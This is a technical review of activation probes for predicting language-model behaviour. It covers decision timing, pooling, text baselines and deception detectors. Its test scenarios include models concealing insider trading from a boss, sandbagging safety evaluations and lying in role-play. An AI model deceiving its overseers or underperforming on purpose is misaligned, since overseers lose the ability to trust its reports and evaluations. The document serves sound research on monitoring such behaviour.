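For the agent that holds a secret, Raghav probed for the same behaviour at two positions. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe scored 0.82 at the last prompt token and 0.91 in the private reasoning that followed. Some of the 0.09 increase may reflect a real disposition that formed as the model sampled its reasoning, and some may come from a written plan that Raghav's keyword search missed. On Qwen3-32B, the probe already scored 0.98 at the last prompt token, so reading at a later position could raise the score very little.

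### Speak or stay silent

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) followed one decision from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and then outputs one symbol to speak or another to stay silent. The conversations are synthetic and contain gaps an assistant could usefully fill, such as a wrong fact or an undefined concept. Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of the decision points. The same model can decide immediately or write a chain of thought first.

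The probe is a logistic regression on one layer at one position, and it predicts which symbol the model will output. Mendi and Bent took several precautions. They chose the layer using the training data alone. They compared speaking and silence within the same kind of conversation, because their examples of the two otherwise came from different sources and a probe could have learned to recognise the source. They also trained a text baseline on word frequencies. On conversations shortened to three lines, the results were:

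| Reading position | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before the chain of thought | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End of the chain of thought | 0.976 |
| Text baseline, prompt only | 0.631 |

Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late rather than gradually. The low scores support part of this conclusion. With three quarters of the reasoning available, the probe did no better than word frequencies in the prompt. Leakage can raise a score but can't explain a low one, so what the model had written by then did not reveal the decision in a form the probe could use.

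**The 0.976 is much weaker evidence, because the probe may be reading a decision the model has already written down.** Reasoning about whether to speak tends to end with a sentence stating the decision, which the final activation can reflect. The text baseline doesn't rule this out, since it uses only the prompt. The jump from 0.631 to 0.976 shows that something in the reasoning predicts the decision, but it could be the words alone. A fair baseline would have used the reasoning as well as the prompt. No measurements were taken between 75% and the end, so we also can't tell whether the score rose before the model wrote its conclusion or just after.

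The experiment is also small. The readings along the chain of thought come from 196 examples at four positions, and with 30% of the examples held out, each test set has about 59. Three quarters of the way through, a short chain of thought may also be at a different stage of the argument than a long one. On full conversations, there was a modest probe signal beyond the text baseline before the reasoning began, so Mendi and Bent limit their early result to the short format.

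Another of their tests suggests that the first half of the reasoning carries some information about the final decision, although the probe at the halfway point did not clearly detect any beyond what the prompt supplied. When they cut the reasoning off halfway and made the model decide, 27.7% of its decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. The probe may have missed the information, or the sample may have been too small.

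The most convincing high score in the paper comes from a version of the model that Mendi and Bent fine-tuned to output its decision directly. At the last prompt token, where there is not yet a trace to read, the probe reached 0.997, against 0.621 for the text baseline. This shows that this kind of probe can find a decision at that position when one exists, which makes the 0.664 for the reasoning model more informative. The high score is unsurprising, however, because the next token is the decision, and the model chooses it from the computation at that position. The score does not show whether the decision existed any earlier.

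### The stated reason and copied text

Mendi and Bent also tested whether the reason a model gives for its decision was present before the model wrote it. Each conversation in the data set is labelled as one of five types, such as factual correction or source identification. GPT-5 sorted the reason stated in each chain of thought into the same five types. The researchers trained a probe on conversations where the two labels agreed, then applied it to the 80 to 90 conversations per model where the labels differed, to see which label the probe's output would match.

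They did this for the base model and for two versions trained further by reinforcement learning. They rewarded both versions for correct decisions, and one of them also for decisions that depended on its own reasoning.

| Model | Position | Matches the data set's type | Matches the stated type | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Before reasoning | 34.8% | 25.8% | 0.311 |
| Base | After reasoning | 20.2% | 40.4% | 0.001 |
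| Rewarded for accuracy | Before reasoning | 20.2% | 51.2% | 0.072 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | After reasoning | 14.3% | 51.2% | 0.102 |
| Also rewarded for using its reasoning | Before reasoning | 36.6% | 29.3% | 0.288 |
| Also rewarded for using its reasoning | After reasoning | 19.5% | 39.0% | 0.006 |

In the first and third models, the late probe sides with the stated reason and the early one does not. It would be tempting to read the late agreement as proof that the explanation was honest. Mendi and Bent warn against this: by the end, the activations contain information about the explanation the model has just written, so the probe may be recovering copied text. **The same warning applies to their decision probe, which reads at the same position.**

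The model rewarded only for accuracy is an exception. Its probe matched the stated reason 51.2% of the time both before the reasoning, when there was no explanation to copy, and after it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence at most. The labels are also unreliable, since two people who sorted 120 of the stated reasons agreed on only 38.3% of them.

Later positions do not always give a probe more information. A probe for the data set's type had a balanced accuracy of 0.506 before the reasoning and 0.335 at its end. Pure guessing gives 0.20, and probes trained on shuffled labels got about 0.29. The decision probe's score rose to 0.976 over the same stretch.

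### Pooling

When a probe pools over a whole response, a short trace of the behaviour can decide the result. Suppose a 100-token reply shows the behaviour only in its last ten tokens, and the probe scores each of those 5 and every other token 0. The mean is 0.5, while the maximum and the average of the last four tokens are both 5. If replies without the behaviour score 0 throughout, all three rules give an AUROC of 1.0. The mean does not show that the whole score came from the last ten tokens.

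*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists rules that lie between the mean and the maximum. One takes the highest average over any window of fixed length, which in the example gives 2.5 for a window of 20 tokens. Another weights each token's score $s_t$ by a softmax with temperature $\phi$:

$$s = \sum_t \frac{e^{s_t/\phi}}{\sum_u e^{s_u/\phi}}\, s_t$$

With $\phi = 1$ the example scores 4.7, close to the maximum, and with $\phi = 10$ it scores 0.77, close to the mean. A lower temperature therefore gives a few high-scoring tokens more influence over the result.

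Published comparisons disagree about which rule is best. For detectors of non-compliant text, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.952 at the last token, 0.932 for the average over the response, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the average over all tokens, including the prompt. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order when they used the prompt and chain of thought to predict whether the final reply would be harmful. Maximum pooling averaged 0.925, mean pooling 0.913 and the last token 0.720. The last token scored lowest in all 28 combinations of model and training data.

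The two results are compatible because the last token of a finished text and the last token of a chain of thought are different reading positions. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that single-token scores moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so any single reading is unreliable. Their pooled probes may also benefit from information in the prompt, since a harmful request makes a harmful reply more likely.

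How the probe is fitted also affects its score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction at the last token and then applied it to every token. Maximum pooling did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. The paper concludes only that a direction fitted at the last token does not transfer to other positions, and leaves open how well a direction fitted on all tokens would do.

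A 2026 forum experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shows how much can depend on the rule. The experimenter trained a probe to separate honest from deceptive replies in 287 role-playing dialogues, then tested it on 912 multiple-choice replies, some of which were sandbagging (giving poor answers on purpose). All the text came from existing data sets, so the model was processing replies it had not written. The experimenter scored the test replies twice, once as they stood and once after replacing each with a short fixed sentence stating the same chosen answer.

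| Pooling rule | Original reply | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Average over the last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised one score and lowered the other. The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The experimenter had chosen the four-token window on a different Llama model and fixed the protocol before running this test, so the result is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of window. Testing only one rule would have led to the wrong general conclusion about whether the template helps.

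The experiment does not identify the cause, because too many things changed together. Each pooling rule had its own trained probe, so the two rows differ in the direction of the probe as well as in the tokens it averages. The template shortened and reworded the reply, removed its reasoning and moved the answer close to the end. Any of these changes could matter more under one rule than the other. The labels stayed the same even though the reasoning that had justified them was gone. The questions themselves may also contain a clue, since a score based only on which data set a question came from reached 0.946. Nobody knows whether the probes used it.

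Finding the cause would take experiments that change one thing at a time, such as varying the tokens while keeping the probe's direction fixed, or shortening a reply without moving its answer. In exploratory runs, removing the formatting tags alone made no meaningful difference, which counts against the simplest explanation. The effect may be specific to the Llama family, since the template barely changed the whole-response score on Gemma-2-9B. Even with the template, neither probe was useful, because both still ranked honest replies above deceptive ones more often than not.

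### Asking afterwards

The last common position comes after the reply is complete. *Did you lie?* (2026) asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at its "yes" or "no" answer. The median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82, and it dropped to 0.79 when the question asked about honesty or truthfulness instead. At this position the activation can reflect both the original lie and the model's answer about it. If a model admits to lying, a probe can succeed by reading the word "yes".

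Researchers can remove that second trace by writing the answer themselves. The follow-up probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) always reads after a "No" that the researchers filled in, so the final token is the same for deceptive and honest replies. Attention can still bring in information from the reply, however. A filled-in answer also does not reliably improve detection. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) added a question about truthfulness with the answer "Yes", and AUROC barely changed on the kind of data the probe was trained on. On other data, AUROC for Llama models ranged from unchanged to much higher, while AUROC for Qwen models fell somewhat.

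Chat software can also change what is visible at this point, because many templates delete the model's earlier reasoning once a new user message arrives. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested the effect of this on models that had answered multiple-choice questions with an answer key in view. A follow-up then asked whether they would have given the same answer without the key. Keeping the earlier reasoning in the context raised the AUROC of every probe on every model tested, though for two of the probes the gain on Kimi K3 was negligible. The reply and the question were the same in both conditions, so a follow-up probe's score is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports whether the reasoning was still in the context.

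## Comparing the probe with a reader of the same text

Listing the text that an activation can reflect shows what a probe could have read, but not whether it used anything else. A researcher can test this by training a second classifier on the words alone, with the same labels and data split, and comparing the two scores. For the volume function, a simple text search matches the probe on the last token, so the probe's score doesn't show that the activations contributed anything beyond the text.

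This text baseline must be given exactly the tokens that the activation can reflect, up to and including the token where the activation is taken. If it is given fewer, the probe gets credit for information that could simply be read in the missing text. Mendi and Bent's comparison has this problem because their probe is applied at the end of the reasoning, while their baseline is given only the prompt. If the baseline is given more, the extra text can contain the behaviour that the probe has to predict.

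Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. Four models wrote 500 stories each. At the end of each event in a story, a probe predicted what kind of event would come next: a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world. The text classifier received the story up to the last text character that the activation covered. It did not receive the instruction to write a story, but that instruction was the same every time and could not have helped.

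A match between the baseline and a probe that reads after the onset suggests outcome leakage. If the probe reads before the onset, a match suggests prompt leakage or clues in the text written so far.

### From word counts to language models

The simplest baselines count words. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, turns a text $d$ into a list of numbers, one for each word $w$ in the vocabulary:

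$$\text{tfidf}(w, d) = n_{w,d} \times \ln\frac{N}{N_w}$$

Here $n_{w,d}$ is how often the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $N_w$ is the number that contain the word. If 100 of 200 replies contain `set_volume`, each occurrence has a weight of ln 2, or 0.69. A word that occurs in every reply has a weight of 0, since ln 1 is 0. Logistic regression on these lists gives the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations. The counts can also be of character sequences. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried four versions on safe and unsafe prompts, and the best one counted sequences of three to five characters.

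Word counts ignore order, so "not bad" looks like a complaint unless the classifier also counts pairs of words. They also treat "car" and "automobile" as unrelated. A probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer, can use the similarity between such words but still ignores their order. *Represented but misread* averages these vectors over the text and uses the average as one of four baselines, alongside word counts, character counts and 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation.

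Input embeddings do not always improve on TF-IDF. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) sorts descriptions into ten emotions. TF-IDF classified 54.6% correctly and the input embeddings 54.5%, while a probe at layer 11 reached 63.6%. The nine extra points come from what the model did with the words in context.

As a stronger baseline, Jung and colleagues used another language model to turn each whole text into 3,072 numbers, and trained a linear classifier on those. They measured average precision, a ranking score that equals the share of positives when predictions are uninformative. For stories by the model OLMo, a constant guess scored 0.472, the better of two text classifiers 0.611 and the probe 0.701, so more than half of the probe's gain over guessing could be achieved from the text alone. Across the four models, the probe led by 0.041 to 0.090 for the next event. For later events it never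 significantly beat both text classifiers, although it still beat a constant guess at least four events ahead.

A large model can still be a weak baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) studied whether an irrelevant detail in a physics problem, such as the floor area of the laboratory, makes Qwen2.5-7B less confident in the right answer. A language model that judged the problems without any training examples, and so had no information about which details affect Qwen's confidence, scored an AUROC of 0.480, slightly worse than chance. TF-IDF, trained on the labels, scored 0.651, and the probe scored 0.760.

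### Measuring what the activations add

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, many of them about events after its training data ended. The model could answer correctly, refuse, or confabulate, which means giving a wrong answer with confidence. Kazei's probes read the last prompt token, and their contribution is

$$h_{\text{adds}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{probe}} - \max_b\, \text{accuracy}_b$$

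where $b$ runs over four baselines. One is TF-IDF. Another uses simple features such as the question's length and the year it mentions. The remaining two add the subject area and then a hand-assigned difficulty category, which an ordinary reader would not have.

| What the probe predicts | Commoner class | TF-IDF | Strongest baseline | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.700 | 0.767 | 0.800 | 0.824 | +2.4 |
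| Correct answer, obscure questions only | 0.667 | 0.752 | 0.830 | 0.805 | −2.5 |
| Refusal rather than confabulation | 0.732 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.894 | +7.4 |
| The same, recent events only | 0.626 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.870 | +9.6 |

For correct answers, the probe beats always guessing the more common class by 12.4 points, TF-IDF by 5.7, and the strongest baseline by 2.4. The last figure is within the noise and slightly overstated, because the probe's accuracy is the best of 29 layers while the baseline's is the best of only four classifiers.

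The margin for refusals is more convincing, at about four times the variation between test folds. Nearly all refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction points towards the word "As", so the probe is probably detecting the model's next word. That is a real forecast, and it is not easy to make from the question's wording. But the size of the margin is uncertain. When a stricter judge relabelled the answers, the lead over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. The refusal margin was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, so a result for one small model is weak evidence about another.

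Subtracting scores can mislead when the text and the activations help with different examples. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the baseline's features to both classifiers. One sees only the text features $B$, and the other sees $B$ together with the activations $\phi$. They measure the uncertainty that remains about the label $Y$ as the average loss of the best classifier in a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$, for example all linear ones:

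$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big]$$

Here $R$ stands for whatever the classifier sees, and $f[R](Y)$ is the probability it gives to the true label. The conditional usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the activations join the text:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi)$$

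In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, half lead to a tool call. The wording is enough to predict what the model will do in 80 of them and gives no clue in the other 20. A linear classifier can predict the outcome from the activations in those 20 cases, but the activations give it no information about the outcome in the other 80.

| The classifier sees | Uncertainty left (bits) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
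| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Text | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Activations | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0 | 1.00 |

The activations supply 0.2 bits about the outcome and the text supplies 0.8. The conditional figure for the activations, given the text, is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 bits, which is all the uncertainty that remains after reading the text. Subtracting the text's figure from the activations' figure instead gives −0.6 bits, or −0.30 in AUROC, which wrongly suggests that the probe is useless.

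Apart from sampling error, subtraction can only underestimate what the activations add. Giving a classifier the text as well as the activations can never worsen the best achievable loss, so the conditional figure is at least as large as the difference. A clearly positive margin like Kazei's for refusals is therefore good evidence that the activations add something to that baseline, but a negative margin does not show that they add nothing.

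Hewitt and colleagues found a real case in ELMo, the earlier language model from the control-task experiments. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits about a word's part of speech at the first layer after the input and 0.16 at the second, as if grammatical information were being lost. When the classifiers were also given the input embedding, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline was a loss of information about which word it was.

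Pimentel and colleagues proved that activations cannot hold more information than the text, so the measure counts only "usable" information. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an encrypted document and its plain version contain the same information about the topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain version. Likewise, a model can make a fact easy for a linear classifier to extract from the activations even if it was hard to extract from the words. The measure depends on the chosen family $\mathcal{V}$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contained every possible function and $B$ were the full text, the activations would always add zero usable information.

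With real data, a small sample can hide the joint classifier's gain because the classifier has more weights to fit. Mishra and colleagues added activations to a model built on nine other measurements, including prompt length and the entropy of the next-token probabilities. AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.772, but the confidence interval for the improvement included zero.

### When word counts are enough

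Word counts work better for some concepts than for others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and transferred them to the smaller Qwen2.5-3B without using any labels there. They also trained TF-IDF classifiers on the same kinds of text.

| Concept | TF-IDF | Transferred probe | Probe on its original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
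| Moderation | 0.874 | 0.836 | 0.890 |
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.966 | 0.975 |

For jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), word counts beat the transferred probe and slightly beat the original one. A probe loses some accuracy when transferred, so the last column is the fairer comparison. For sentiment, which depends more on how words combine, both probes beat word counts by more than 0.13.

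Lee and Kondor then built test sets in which positive and negative examples had similar vocabulary. On toxicity, TF-IDF fell from 0.904 to 0.706, while the transferred probe fell only from 0.951 to 0.852. They take results like this as evidence that probes are more robust. On jailbreaking, though, TF-IDF fell from 0.982 to 0.828 and the probe from 0.934 to 0.778. These losses are almost identical, as one would expect if both relied on the same words. Another test dropped every example containing one of the 50 words most useful to TF-IDF, which left no jailbreaks to test on.

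Stock phrases can have the same effect within a single study. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to recognise steps in a model's reasoning. Overall, the probes beat the best word-based classifier on all three models. The main exception was the step of breaking a problem into parts, where the models' wording was so fixed that word counts did slightly better.

The probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* detects conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, and it far outperformed a TF-IDF classifier on six data sets. The design put the TF-IDF classifier, which relies on word counts, at a disadvantage. Both classifiers were trained on synthetic text and tested mostly on real conversations with a different vocabulary. The researchers had also removed training examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label.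 Removing them is a sensible way to stop a probe from learning shortcuts, but it means the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary training data.

### Removing the telling words

A researcher can remove the most predictive words from the test data and check whether the probe still works, instead of training a rival classifier. *The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper on detecting malicious requests, reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when such words were removed.

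**A probe with an AUROC below 0.10 still separates malicious requests from harmless ones, but ranks them in the wrong order.** With no signal, the AUROC would be about 0.5. At 0.10, the probe ranks harmless requests above malicious ones in 90% of pairs, so reversing its sign would give 0.90. Suppose every malicious request scores 10, with 9 of those points coming from telling words, and every harmless request scores 2. The AUROC is 1.0. Without the telling words, the malicious requests score 1, below the harmless ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.

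The collapse is strong evidence that the probe depended on those words. The activations may still contain other information about intent, since they still differ between the two groups, but the editing could have caused that difference if it changed malicious requests more than harmless ones. Training a new probe on edited text would help show what information about intent remains. In a small pilot, training on pairs of requests with the same vocabulary but different intent made the probe more robust, which suggests that the original training data were part of the problem. *False Sense of Security* traces the failure of similar probes on new data to trigger words and patterns of instruction.

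For behaviours of the model itself, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports smaller but still large losses. When its researchers filtered out text, such as system prompts and chains of thought, that revealed sandbagging, sycophancy or bias, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. This fall is ambiguous if the deleted text also caused the behaviour, because a model that isn't told to sandbag may have no disposition to sandbag for the probe to detect. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it, which avoids this problem. On those models the probes scored 0.58 for bias, against 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 for sandbagging, against 0.89.

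### Walk or drive

Researchers can sort the readings by the surrounding words without changing the text. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Heejin Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. To look for this commitment before the model stated it, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations that a researcher inserts into it. Jo took activations from five places before the answer in each of 22 runs and asked the oracle whether the model was going to say walk or drive.

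To check for lexical leakage from the words "walk" and "drive", Jo sorted the 110 readings in two ways, first by the five tokens whose activations went into the oracle and then by the 25 tokens on either side:

| Words in the text | Oracle's readings |
|---|---|
| "Walk" among the five tokens | 2 of 8 were "walk" |
| No "walk" among the five tokens | 64 of 102 were "walk" |
| Only "walk" nearby | 12 of 13 were "walk" |
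| Only "drive" nearby | 3 of 6 were "drive" |
| Both nearby | 52 of 89 were "walk", 20 were "drive" |

The first row shows far fewer readings of "walk" than the second, but it should show more if the oracle were copying the tokens it received. The wider passage does seem to matter, since the oracle nearly always gave "walk" when only that word was nearby. The most useful readings are the 89 with both words nearby. "Walk" was clearly more common in these, although on unrelated prompts the oracle preferred "drive" in 19 of 23 usable readings.

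Readings from the same run are not independent, so Jo also counted runs. Where both words were nearby, "walk" had the majority in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 1 of 8 unrelated prompts (p = 0.01). It had the majority in 9 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk", a borderline result (p = 0.051), and in all six that ended in "drive" (p = 0.002). Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late.

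The sorting also cannot exclude the possibility that the oracle may be answering the question itself. The oracle is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, which nearly always gets this question wrong. If it recovered only the question from the activations, it might answer "walk" even in runs that were heading for "drive". Unrelated prompts cannot test for this because they do not contain the question. A better baseline would be an ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B that reads the same text up to the same token and predicts the answer. The oracle is also unreliable. At the answer itself, it found "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when Jo offered the two options, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked an open question.

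### How strong should the reader be?

A weak text baseline makes the probe's advantage look larger. Lee and Kondor's word-count baseline for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000, which cut the transferred probe's lead from 0.116 to 0.048 without any change to the probe. The advantage also depends on which text the baseline uses. For three of Jung and colleagues' four models, an embedding of only the recent context predicted the next event better than either of their main text classifiers, though still not as well as the probe. It is therefore safer to try several baselines, train them on as many labels as the probe had, and report the margin over the best.

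If a probe only ties with a very strong reader, that does not prove that the probe detects only words. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a good reader can predict a refusal. The model's activations may encode the same prediction, computed from the same request, and a probe may be detecting it. In the high-stakes study, Llama-3.1-8B averaged an AUROC of 0.877 when prompted to judge the conversations, and a probe on its activations averaged 0.887. The same network's computation produced both results, so it would be odd to conclude that the activations held nothing but words. However, because of the tie, the probe's score alone cannot show that the probe detects something a reader would miss.

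*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this problem in methods that, like Jo's oracle, describe activations in words. On some tasks, a language model that saw only the input text did as well as these methods or better. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and had another model answer from the reconstruction. If that works equally well, the original method may only have been recovering the text and reasoning about it.

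A reader that sees only the text, however strong, cannot explain a difference between two models that process identical text, because it must give the same answer for both. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used copies of a base model that had each learned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. Three copies received the same message in the same chat template, and a method for putting activations into words gave a different answer for each.

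## Deceptive text and the intent to deceive

Deception is a hard test for any probe, because a typical lie offers three things to detect at once: a false statement, the topic of lying, and the intent to mislead. Researchers who worry about scheming models care mostly about the intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. In a few ordinary cases the three come apart:

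| Case | False statement | About deception | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trader lies about having used a tip | Yes | Often | Yes |
| A sarcastic remark | Yes | No | No |
| An actor recites a liar's line | Yes | Yes | No |
| An honest confession to an earlier lie | No | Yes | No |
| A true but misleading answer | No | No | Yes |

If researchers test a probe only on plain lies and harmless chat, a high score could come from any of the three columns.

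### Training on half a fact

The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who tested them on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. To train one of the probes, they used teacher forcing to put the same factual statement into the model's turn twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They dropped the last five tokens so that the statement broke off before it could be true or false. They then used each remaining token as a training example and fitted a logistic regression to predict which instruction had come before it.

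They trained another probe on role-play, in which a short scenario gives the model's character a reason to lie. For example, an athlete with a swollen ankle wants to play in front of scouts, and the coach asks how the ankle is. Yoo and Skapars (2026), who reused this data in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, report that GPT-4o labelled each reply as honest, ambiguous or deceptive. The deceptive examples contain complete lies.

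To score a new reply, both probes average their scores over every token, so a long honest passage can dilute a short lie. Because the instruction-pair probe trains on unfinished facts but scores finished lies, the wording of a lie can affect the score even though that wording played no part in training.

In a follow-up variant, the researcher asks the model whether its reply was deceptive and applies the probe to the answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reused a probe trained without such questions, whereas *Did you lie?* trains its probe on conversations that include the question.

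The test scenarios included a model that conceals insider trading from its boss and one that deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the alarm threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching 95 to 99% of deceptive replies.

*Did you lie?* replicated the method behind the second of these results and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the method flags whole replies by their average token score. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive role-play replies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect AUROC.

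As Gupta and colleagues point out, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also acknowledged that their probes can detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* adds that the instruction-pair probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies. The clearest case is a confession such as "I hid the tip from my manager", which is honest but entirely about deception. A topic detector would flag it, but an intent detector would not.

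### The instruction as a leak

Using the same statement in both classes, as in Bajwa and Poesio's deception set-up, removes outcome leakage from the training data but leaves prompt leakage. More data cannot reduce the prompt leakage, because the instruction determines the label. The probe could be detecting the word "dishonest", the model's preparation to say something false, or the tone of a shady character that the model has taken on. Any of these would separate the training examples equally well.

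Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this situation perfect aliasing. If two labels agree on every training example, training for one is the same computation as training for the other, and the result cannot reveal which of them the probe measures. Jayabahu demonstrates this with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same. With a rival they are always opposite, so every pair of trials that a probe ranks correctly for one label it ranks wrongly for the other:

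$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to the rival on every trial tested. A "truth" probe trained only on ally trials then scored 0.006 on rival trials. The same probe scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer, and a probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. The second probe had about twice as many training examples. It may also be reading a retained copy of the bit, since the prompt states it.

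When two labels are aliased, a probe may follow either one. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, but probes trained on their ally trials still tracked the truth, at 0.815 and 0.969. For instruction pairs, the aliased labels are "the prompt asked for dishonesty" and "the model intends to deceive". Telling them apart requires examples where only one is true, such as when a model lies without being asked to.

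### What the inference needs

Four things have to be true before "the probe fires on lies" supports "the probe detects the intent to deceive":

- **Intent in the training data.** The examples labelled deceptive involve an actual intent to deceive.
- **No substitute.** The probe learned that intent, and not something that merely accompanied it in training.
- **The same intent elsewhere.** The intent in the training examples resembles the intent in the lies the probe is supposed to catch.
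- **Intent before the lie.** The probe's success does not depend on reading the lie after the model has written it.

The claim that the training data contains an intent to deceive is already doubtful for instruction pairs, because the model is told to pretend, somebody else chose its words, and nobody in the conversation ends up with a false belief.

Role-play can also produce deceptive text without an intent to deceive. In an example from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. The model gives a false assurance and adds stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. A novelist who writes a liar's dialogue is not trying to fool the reader. The insider-trading test is open to the same objection, since the model plays a trading bot called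 Alpha with an elaborate backstory.

A prompt can also change what a model believes, and a false statement that the model believes isn't a lie. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the fictional scenarios. The same false sentence could therefore be sincere in one conversation and role-play in another.

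*Telling FIBS* avoids these difficulties by training probes to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false. It explicitly sets aside deceptive intent. Its tests include a denial that is a lie when one model makes it and true when another does. Such a detector would catch deception that relies on a lie but miss misleading truths. Targeting knowing falsehoods also makes sarcasm harder to classify, because a sarcastic remark is a knowing falsehood too.

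### False alarms on harmless falsehoods

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the probes had learned a proxy for the intent to deceive. They ran both original probes on replies that contain falsehoods or lines from a lie but in which the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so any alarm is a false alarm.

| Test | What the model does | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Completes a fact with obvious irony | 87–100% |
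| Wrong answers only | Plays a game whose rule is to answer falsely | 87–100% |
| Recital | Repeats a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Translation | Translates a deceptive reply into Spanish | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords a deceptive reply | Below 36% |
| Alien | Describes Earth as a newly arrived alien | Below 36% |
| Medieval peasant | States what a 14th-century farmer would believe | 96% (role-play probe), 4% (instruction-pair probe) |

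These results count directly against the "no substitute" premise. Both probes flagged nearly every sarcastic remark, although the irony was plain. But they didn't fire on everything connected with lying. In the published translation example, the prompt describes a worker inventing an illness and even mentions deception, so a detector triggered by any mention of the topic should have done much worse on that test. Averaging may explain this. In the published examples, the recited line is the whole reply, while the translated and paraphrased lines come with explanations from a helpful assistant, which could lower the average.

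The alien result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so a probe that only detected false statements would correctly not flag it.

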